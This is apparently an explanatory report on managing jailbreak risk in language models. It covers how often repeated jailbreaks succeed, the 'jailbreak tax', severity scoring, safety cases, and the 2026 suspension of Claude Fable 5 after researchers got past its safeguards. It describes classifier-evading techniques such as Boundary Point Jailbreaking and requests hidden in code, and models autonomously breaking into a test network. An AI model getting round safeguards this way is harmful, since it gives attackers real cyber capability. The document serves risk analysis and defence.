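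An average refusal rate is not enough to tell whether repeating a failed jailbreak could eventually work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests with jailbreaks for cyberattacks. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. But the average would be the same if 8.5% of the jailbreaks always worked and the rest never did. A limit of 20 attempts would then make no difference to someone repeating a failed jailbreak, who would never succeed, or to someone with a working one, who would need only one attempt.

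Some real attacks are closer to this second case. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) ran Boundary Point Jailbreaking, AISI's automated search, against the company's own classifiers. They then tried the jailbreaks from that one search on 25 harmful biology questions, and 92% to 100% of the exchanges got past the classifier, depending on the model.

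In a search like this, most attempts fail until the attacker finds something that works, and after that most succeed. Limiting attempts therefore helps during the search but not once someone has shared the result. The formula overestimates the danger from someone who keeps repeating one bad idea, and underestimates it from someone who learns from each failure or copies another person's jailbreak. Defenders also affect later attempts by closing the attacker's account or retraining the classifier.

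### The jailbreak tax

Jailbreaking a model can make its answers worse. In a 2025 paper, Nikolić and colleagues called this loss of quality the "jailbreak tax". They made models refuse harmless questions, such as mathematics problems, then jailbroke the models and checked how many answers were still right. In Zhu and colleagues' summary of the results for eight attacks on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the loss ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%. It was greatest when the attacker used another language model to rephrase the request.

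If every jailbreak had a high tax, attackers would get mostly wrong answers, which would give developers extra protection. Zhu and colleagues tested whether the tax is still high for stronger models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave the models five sets of harmless science questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers, and 19 of the 28 hid the request in some kind of code. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

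When jailbroken, the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% when it had as much time as possible to reason. Even when jailbroken, it did better on all five sets of questions than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Stronger models lose less partly because they are better at reading codes. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which leaves the question itself unchanged, reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by 2%.

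Jailbreaks still reduce models' performance on some tasks. Across the five models, they reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, the average loss was 40%. An attacker who needs the model to carry out a complicated project may therefore lose more of its capability than one who wants a fact.

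Zhu and colleagues tested models from only one company and assumed that results for harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also can't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. But these limitations barely weaken their main recommendation that developers should not count on the tax when they argue that a model is safe. Boundary Point Jailbreaking gets past the classifiers with almost no loss of accuracy, and one such attack is enough to make the tax unreliable. The risk can therefore rise with each new model even if its safeguards fail no more often than before, because each failure gives the attacker better help.

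### What the safeguards hold back

The value of a jailbreak to an attacker also depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. The AI Security Institute measured this in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) by testing three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The models had to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Unlike in the institute's earlier simulations, the designers had not deliberately left a way in.

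*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built the network with a security company, SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The models received one instruction, to gain control of the research department's Windows computers, and no human help.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
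| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models devised and tested new techniques and built some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

Several test conditions favoured the models. No security team was watching the network or responding to the attack. Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services from the start, so they began almost as if they had already broken in, although they had no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s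 hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

In other respects, the test may understate what the models can do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes AISI's description of the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". With a larger budget, better tools or an expert's guidance, the models might have carried out attacks faster or managed more difficult ones.

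The result does not show that a customer could do the same with the public version. OpenAI told the Guardian that it had released the model with tighter safeguards, and that it vets people who want broader access. But the test does show how much now depends on such measures. A few years ago most people could not have broken into a hardened network, whatever a chatbot told them. If a model can do it for $168, lack of skill and the price will stop few attackers, so the safeguards and the network's own defences have to stop them.

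Nobody has published how often a jailbroken copy of the public version would succeed in the same test. A long attack gives the safeguards many chances to intervene, but what happens after a block can matter more than how often blocks occur. Suppose an attack needs 50 steps and the safeguards independently block each attempt at a step 10% of the time. If one block ends the attack, it has a 0.5% chance of success. If the attacker can retry blocked steps, the attack will almost certainly succeed, after about 56 attempts instead of 50.

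### Scoring a jailbreak

Software engineers rate the severity of a flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The shared key in Rockwell's controllers scored 10.0 on it. The base score, from 0 to 10, depends on how easily an attacker can reach and exploit the flaw and how much damage this would do to the system and its data. The score is useful as a common language, but Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* cautions that it is not very useful by itself for deciding what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that it ignores whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether the affected machine is exposed. CISA no longer uses the score to set patching deadlines for federal agencies, and now uses a procedure that accounts for such circumstances.

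In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a similar scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It rates a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
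- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can find or obtain it

The sum of the four scores gives a level from 0 (informational) through 1 (low), 2 (medium) and 3 (high) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for example if a repair would take a long time, but may not lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is level 0, whatever its other scores.

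Anthropic's scale rates what a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, whereas CVSS rates the flaw itself. Anthropic illustrates its scale with Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021 in a very widely used logging component. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated high because the capability gain would have been large. A jailbreak that led a model to find the same flaw today would get a 0, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. Log4Shell's CVSS score is still 10.0.

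This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks a developer should repair first, but the severity score of every individual jailbreak could fall while the danger to the public grew. If people can jailbreak several companies' models into giving the same dangerous help, each company can give its own jailbreak a low score because the help is available from the others. An open-weight model with the same ability would lower the score for everyone.

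The scale also gives more weight to jailbreaks that help experts than to those that help only novices. Experts can do more damage with a new technique, but there are far more novices, and safeguards have the best chance of stopping them.

Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so some of the companies writing it would have their own models judged by it. Anthropic also had a recent stake in the result. It had just had to suspend Fable 5 over a jailbreak that, by its own tests, unlocked nothing that weaker models could not do, and such a jailbreak would score low on the capability gain axis. This is a good reason for someone else to control the scale, though it doesn't make the axis wrong.

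Resilient Cyber makes the same objection to the outline that Anthropic published on 30 June, and adds that the four criteria ignore where a model is used. A jailbroken customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers, yet the same technique would get the same score on both. The July draft keeps the same four criteria, so this criticism still applies. The article would prefer an independent organisation to host the scale, such as OWASP, a software security non-profit. The article's author helped found OWASP's own scoring project for AI, and so also has an interest in the matter.

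A different scheme shows how much a score depends on what its designers choose to count. 0din.ai, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, published the *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, which uses this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of companies affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects unlocked + 0.3 × quality of answers)

Under the formula, a jailbreak that affects three companies out of five, seven models out of ten and two subjects out of three, with answers of 80% quality, scores 6.95. One that works perfectly on every subject, but on only one of 31 models and one of five companies, scores about 6.5, yet it could easily be more dangerous if that model were the most capable in the world. The formula also gives every subject equal weight, although its standard tests include both reciting a novel and making a nerve agent.

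### From test results to expected harm

A severity score helps a developer choose what to repair, but does not show whether the model is safe enough to release. To show that, some engineers write a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), following a British Ministry of Defence standard, defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

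The simplest safety case for a language model is that it lacks the ability to do serious harm. After results such as those from Zero Energy, developers of the strongest models can no longer make that case for cyberattacks and have to argue instead that their safeguards keep the risk low enough.

Clymer and colleagues describe how a hypothetical developer could measure residual risk. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent one route to large-scale harm. Testers then try to get the system to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each tester completes per hour of work. Testers keep their accounts throughout, but each time the system would have banned an account, the developer adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new one.

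The developer then estimates how many novices would attempt the harm, how long they would persist, and how likely they would be to succeed with and without the model. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 2,000 novices a year make a serious attempt at a kind of attack that would cost society £1 billion.

| Situation | Expected successes per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
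| No model: each has a 1 in 100,000 chance | 0.02 | £20 million |
| Model without safeguards: each has a 1 in 5,000 chance | 0.4 | £400 million |
| Model with safeguards that 10% of novices have the patience to defeat | 0.058 | £58 million |

In the last row, 200 people have the better chance and the other 1,800 have the worse one. The model adds £38 million a year to the £20 million that society already faces. If the developer has set a limit of £50 million a year on the amount added, it can release the model.

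The example shows how fragile the conclusion can be. If 20% of novices were patient enough instead of 10%, the model would add £76 million, well over the limit. The developer can't find out which percentage is right by testing the safeguards, because it depends on how determined the attackers are. Clymer and colleagues would ask experts to estimate it. Experts may have little to go on, because few people have attempted such attacks and those who have rarely discuss how patient they were.

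The case also depends on novices having to defeat the safeguards themselves, but many would rather copy a jailbreak that a skilled person had published. Clymer and colleagues partly deal with this by having the testers watch social media and black markets and the developer buy jailbreaks that novices could afford. They also require the developer to bring the risk back down within a set time of noticing a problem, and suggest a month as a placeholder. In the example, one month in which a public jailbreak made the safeguards useless would add about £32 million. With the other 11 months, the year's total would be about £67 million, again over the limit. The developer would have to respond faster or start with stronger safeguards.

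The developer can check one of the remaining assumptions by comparing the safeguards it tested with those it released. It is harder to show that the experts' requests cover everything an attacker might ask, or that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does with customers. The argument covers only novices on one route to harm, so it would not have covered the state-sponsored group that used Claude for espionage in 2025.

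A safety case is still useful despite these weaknesses. If a developer reports only that testers needed 40 hours to find a jailbreak, everyone else has to guess whether 40 hours is enough. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why it is enough, and anyone who disagrees can point to the number they would change.

### Accepting a risk for other people

If the water company wears out its pump, it pays for a new one, so its director is the right person to accept that risk. The director can't accept the risk of flooding the houses next door in the same way. When an industrial site endangers its neighbours, governments usually set a limit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that a site may impose on a member of the public. It also expects companies to reduce smaller risks as far as reasonably practicable.

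The US official who authorises a federal system also accepts risks on behalf of outsiders, including other organisations and the country as a whole, but works for a government that voters can remove. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer chooses the limit, runs the tests and decides whether the model passes. It also earns money from the release, while much of the harm from a jailbreak would fall on people who may never have used the model.

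Leaving part of the decision to the developer makes sense because it knows the system best and can respond to a new jailbreak within days, whereas a regulator might take months. Refusing every risk would also hurt outsiders, since the same models help defenders find and fix flaws. It would still be fairer for a public body, rather than the developer, to decide how much risk is tolerable and which attackers the safeguards must withstand. The developer would then write the safety case, independent testers would try to break it, and a named executive would sign for the result.

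Deployers face a smaller version of the same problem. A recruitment firm can accept the risk that a hidden instruction in a CV gives it a worse shortlist, but it has much less right to accept the risk that an agent leaks applicants' addresses, especially if it hasn't told them that an agent will read their files.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. Accepting a risk until a set date assumes that the owner can stop using the model on that date, but a developer that publishes a model's weights accepts the risk for as long as anyone keeps a copy. This includes risks from jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

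## Withdrawal: when the remaining risk is too great

Withdrawal means taking a component out of use because the remaining risk is too great. US federal agencies must do this with old firewalls and routers by set deadlines. A developer can withdraw a hosted language model within hours, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. However, any capable model that replaces it will have the same kind of weakness. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is public.

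### Removing old network equipment

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, can give civilian federal agencies orders called binding operational directives. *BOD 22-01*, issued in 2021, required agencies to fix every flaw in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities by a set date. An agency that couldn't do so had to take the equipment off its network. CISA granted no waivers, but it counted isolation as removal, so an agency could keep an old machine running if it closed off most access to it.

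CISA revoked this directive in June 2026 and replaced it with BOD 26-04, according to *CISA tells govt agencies to patch critical exploited flaws in 3 days* (Toulas, 2026). CISA (2026) warned at the time that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. Agencies now have three days to deal with the most urgent flaws. These include any flaw that attackers already exploit and that gives them total control of a system open to the internet, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Other flaws have deadlines of 14 or 60 days, or can wait for the next major upgrade. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, adds that taking a system off the internet can change its deadline, so a partial withdrawal may give an agency more time for the repair.

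A separate directive, BOD 26-02 of 5 February 2026, deals with equipment that will get no more repairs. It covers edge devices, such as firewalls and routers, which connect an organisation's network to the outside world. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet written with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls a device unsupported when its manufacturer no longer looks for defects or issues patches. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy sets out what agencies must do:

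| Deadline | Required action |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Update devices to a version the vendor supports, if there is one |
| 3 months (May 2026) | Report which devices on CISA's list of unsupported models they have |
| 12 months (February 2027) | Remove the listed devices whose support has ended by then |
| 18 months (August 2027) | Remove all other unsupported edge devices they have identified |
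| 24 months (February 2028) | Have a process for finding devices that are about to lose support and removing them in time |

CISA's main reason is that attackers, including some who work for governments, are already using such devices to get into federal networks. Decipher's *US Gov Directive Cracks Down on Unsupported Edge Devices* (2026) quotes CISA calling the threat "substantial and constant". If someone finds a new flaw in an unsupported firewall, the flaw will stay open for as long as the firewall is in use. According to SANS, CISA also says that edge devices reach far into a network and often connect to the systems that manage staff logins.

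Compensating controls are also harder to find for a firewall than for a controller. A firewall has to face the internet to do its job, so its owner can't isolate it, and other old equipment often depends on it for protection.

Agencies already had to phase out unsupported systems under federal policy, so the main change is the deadlines. Agencies that miss them face no direct fines or legal penalties, but TechSpot reports that CISA and the White House budget office will publish agencies' progress. Some delay is likely because, as an expert told ClearanceJobs, an agency can't remove a firewall until it has a tested replacement ready, and government purchasing is slow.

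### Why factories may keep old controllers

BOD 26-02 exempts operational technology. CISA's directives also apply only to federal agencies, so a private factory or a city's water utility can decide for itself what to do about old equipment.

Operators have good reasons to treat controllers differently. If the water company in the earlier examples removed its old controller, it would have to fill the tank by hand or stop supplying water. A new controller might not work with the existing pump and screens, and engineers would have to test the whole process again. The company can also keep the old controller fairly safe behind a gateway, because nobody on the internet needs to reach it.

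This last reason doesn't apply to a controller that is open to the internet, like those that attackers disrupted at American water and energy sites in 2026. Its owner may still be unable to replace it quickly, but should at least disconnect it.

By the same reasoning, a public chatbot is more like a firewall than a controller. It has to accept text from strangers, so its owner cannot isolate it from attackers without closing the service. A model that sorts a company's own files on a sealed network is more like the controller, so its owner has a better case for keeping it despite a known weakness.

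### Jobs that a language model should not have

An owner can also withdraw a model from one job and keep it for others. In the NCSC's article on prompt injection, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice if an organisation could not accept the risk that remains after its protections are in place. The article sets no threshold but suggests finding one by assuming that an attacker can use every tool the model has and asking what the worst result would be.

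For example, a pharmacy might want a model to read patients' emails and change their repeat prescriptions. A hidden instruction in an email could change someone's dose. If the pharmacy has no reliable check outside the model, it should not use a model for this job, however rarely the attack would succeed. It could still have the model draft replies for a pharmacist to read, or let patients request changes through an ordinary web form.

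David C also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. A pharmacy that believed such a claim might go ahead with a use it would otherwise have rejected.

#### Advice for industrial plants

Official advice on industrial plants is firmer. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries published together, warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Safety here means protecting people and property from physical harm, for instance by shutting down a pump before a tank overflows.

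The agencies base this warning on reliability. A language model can make up a plausible but false answer, and an operator who trusts it could damage equipment or endanger people. The agencies list prompt injection separately, as a security risk, so the warning would still apply to a model that nobody could jailbreak or mislead. The possibility of an attack strengthens it.

The guidance still leaves industrial companies some uses for language models. These models typically run on the business network and use data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models check for faults closer to the machines. CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the plant so that the AI system doesn't need lasting access to the plant, and limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. The water company could use a language model to read a year of maintenance reports and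 suggest when to service the pump, but the emergency shutdown should depend on something much simpler, such as a float switch.

The guidance also covers how to stop using AI. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so the agencies advise owners to specify in the contract when the AI features can be switched off, and to keep control over switching them off. The process should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual operation. But staff who rely on AI may forget how to run the equipment without it, and few plants are well prepared for manual operation even now. An owner who wants to be able to withdraw a model therefore has to keep staff practised in working without it.

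### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The suspension of Fable 5 was much more abrupt. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, traced the government's action to this discovery. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the White House, according to WireByte's *US Bans Fable 5* (2026). Amazon is one of Anthropic's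 major partners and supplies it with computing power.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

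#### The government's reasons

The Commerce Department acted on national security grounds, but the order gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

Two days later, a senior official gave a further reason. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported the official's view that the company had dealt recklessly with the vulnerabilities and that this had damaged the government's trust. On this account, the government objected to Anthropic's conduct as well as to the jailbreak.

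That could be a sound reason for withdrawal. CISA orders old firewalls removed because their makers have stopped dealing with new flaws, and a developer that ignored reports of jailbreaks would leave its customers in a similar position. But the official's charge is hard to assess without knowing what Anthropic did in those three days.

#### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It found that several less capable models could identify them, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set the new model apart.

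Some security researchers agreed, including Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty programme. They objected that the prompts were ordinary defensive work. Defenders have to find a program's flaws before they can fix them, and they often write a demonstration to prove that a flaw is real.

The objection is strong, but it doesn't settle whether the model was safe, because an attacker has to find a flaw before using it. The more important question is how much Fable 5 added to what attackers could already get elsewhere. Anthropic's comparison suggests that it added nothing in the cases Amazon reported, but the same technique could still have worked on harder targets, where a weaker model would have failed.

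Anthropic's account also changed. On 12 June the company described the technique as identifying a few minor flaws that were already known. It did not mention the exploit code until 30 June, after more than two weeks of reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government.

Like Amazon, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a colleague, Giorgi Giglemiani, found a jailbreak. Davies wrote on the day of the release that they had needed only a few hours to find one that produced malicious answers, and that after two more days of work it sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. The Stack, which quoted the post, could not tell whether this had influenced the order.

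The AISI result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Davies and Giglemiani evidently had access before the release, so Anthropic may have strengthened the safeguards afterwards, or the two sides may have meant different things by "harmful". Still, Amazon's report looks like a weak reason to withdraw the model, and AISI's result would have been a better one.

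#### The return

Anthropic worked with the US government on the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine programming. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extremely strong.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Miller (2026) reported on 30 June in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls after a review. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models and quick warning of significant jailbreaks. It began drafting a severity scale with other companies.

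The new classifier inconveniences honest programmers by blocking something that Anthropic regarded as harmless. If Anthropic was right about Amazon's report, the classifier made the product worse without making people much safer. But if the government was right to be alarmed, blocking one technique was a modest response, since someone could find another.

The procedure was also worse than the one for old firewalls. Agencies know which devices they must remove, by what date, and what may replace them. Anthropic received an order that took effect immediately and did not explain what would have to change before the model could return. An emergency can justify that speed, but within a few days the government could still have stated the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to require a fair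 and open process. Such a process would serve Anthropic's own interests, but it would also benefit its customers.

It also objected that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is probably true, because testers have found narrow jailbreaks even in the best-protected models. A workable rule would have to depend on how much harm a jailbreak makes possible.

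### When the replacement has the same weakness

When an agency replaces an unsupported firewall, it gets rid of the old flaw and gains a vendor that will fix new ones. A company that replaces one language model with another still has a model that people can jailbreak, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Fable 5 returned to service as the same model with an additional classifier.

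Withdrawal can still reduce harm if the replacement is less capable or better protected. But it can also increase harm, depending on what attackers use instead. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a new model, and its developer withdraws it. The figures below are invented.

| Model the attackers use | Attackers who get past the safeguards | Harm per success | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new model, if it stays available | 1 | £10 million | £10 million |
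| An older, weaker model with weaker safeguards | 10 | £0.2 million | £2 million |
| A rival's equally capable model with weaker safeguards | 10 | £10 million | £100 million |

In the second row, withdrawal helps even though the older model is easier to jailbreak, because jailbreaking it gives an attacker much less. In the third row, withdrawal makes matters ten times worse. An order against one developer therefore makes the most sense while that developer is well ahead of the others. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, which gave the government a better reason to act than the jailbreak did. The table doesn't include the harm to honest users, including defenders who lose a tool for finding flaws before attackers do.

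Under BOD 26-02, CISA decides which devices must be removed based on whether anyone still maintains them, and that test would also work well for language models. A hosted model is fairly well maintained while its developer looks for new jailbreaks and retrains the classifiers. If the developer stops, the protection will weaken as people find new jailbreaks, even though the model hasn't changed. A company with dozens of products built on language models would do well to list them, with the date support ends for each product's model.

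### Restricting access

A developer can also withdraw a model from most people and keep it available to a few. The clearest example is Mythos 5, which the government let return before Fable 5 even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense because the government knew which organisations would use it. A member of the public might be a criminal posing as a security engineer, and neither the model nor a classifier can reliably detect this. It is also easier to vet an organisation once than to judge the purpose of each of its requests.

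Restricted access would have made the June order less disruptive too. If Anthropic had already checked its customers' nationality, it could have complied without cutting off Americans. But these checks take time to set up, and many people would not want to show a passport to use a chatbot.

Limiting access to a short list of partners has other drawbacks. Volunteers who maintain widely used free software, and small companies outside the United States, may need a strong model to find flaws in their own software but have little chance of getting onto the list. A criminal can also steal an approved organisation's login, as happened with the access key described in Anthropic's 2026 report on misuse.

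Restricting who can use a model does little to prevent prompt injection, because even a vetted user such as a bank may run an agent that reads a web page written by an attacker.

### Removing a dangerous ability

A developer may be able to keep a model in use but remove the ability that makes it dangerous. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, by cutting material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026).

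The model therefore failed about twice as many tasks as it otherwise would have, but it still passed four out of five. Its predecessor had scored only 33%. Moonshot's other improvements added far more hacking ability than the removal took away.

This is not very surprising, because a model that is good at finding mistakes in code can find the ones that attackers could exploit. A developer would probably have to make the model poor at programming to remove the ability completely. The method is more likely to work for some weapons, where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised and fewer people need it for their work.

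Removal's advantage over a classifier is that it also affects copies on private computers. However, someone who has the weights and can get the missing material can train the model on it. That takes more skill and money than switching off a classifier, so removal would stop some attackers. The loss also affects defenders, who need to understand attacks to prevent them.

### Copies that nobody can recall

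Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because every request went through computers that the company or its partners controlled. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can run it offline and share copies, and the developer doesn't know who has it.

A government could order websites to delete the model's files and ban companies from using it. Hosting companies would stop offering the model, and most businesses would obey. New users would find it harder to get, and those without powerful computers might be unable to run it. But criminals, the people a withdrawal most needs to stop, could ignore the order if they already had a copy.

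Old firewalls are easier to withdraw than released models, even though their makers can't switch them off remotely either. An agency can find its own devices and unplug them, and usually wants to. The devices also wear out and can't be copied for free, while a model's files last as long as anyone keeps them. Some of the model's dangers will fade, because a flaw it can exploit today may be patched everywhere in a few years, but instructions for making a poison will still work.

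Open weights also limit what withdrawing a hosted model can achieve. In Anthropic's tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and Moonshot usually publishes its models' weights. Even if the government had shut down every hosted model that could find these vulnerabilities, people with their own copies of such a model could have kept using it.

The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to decide whether the risk is acceptable before publishing the weights. Releasing a hosted version first gives the developer time to reconsider. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 12 days after the model's release, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). During those 12 days, Moonshot could still have kept the weights private if testers had found something alarming. The testers would also need access to the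 weights, because an attacker with a copy can retrain the model as well as jailbreak it. After publication, Moonshot could warn people about a danger, but they would have to protect themselves, for instance by patching the software that the model might attack.
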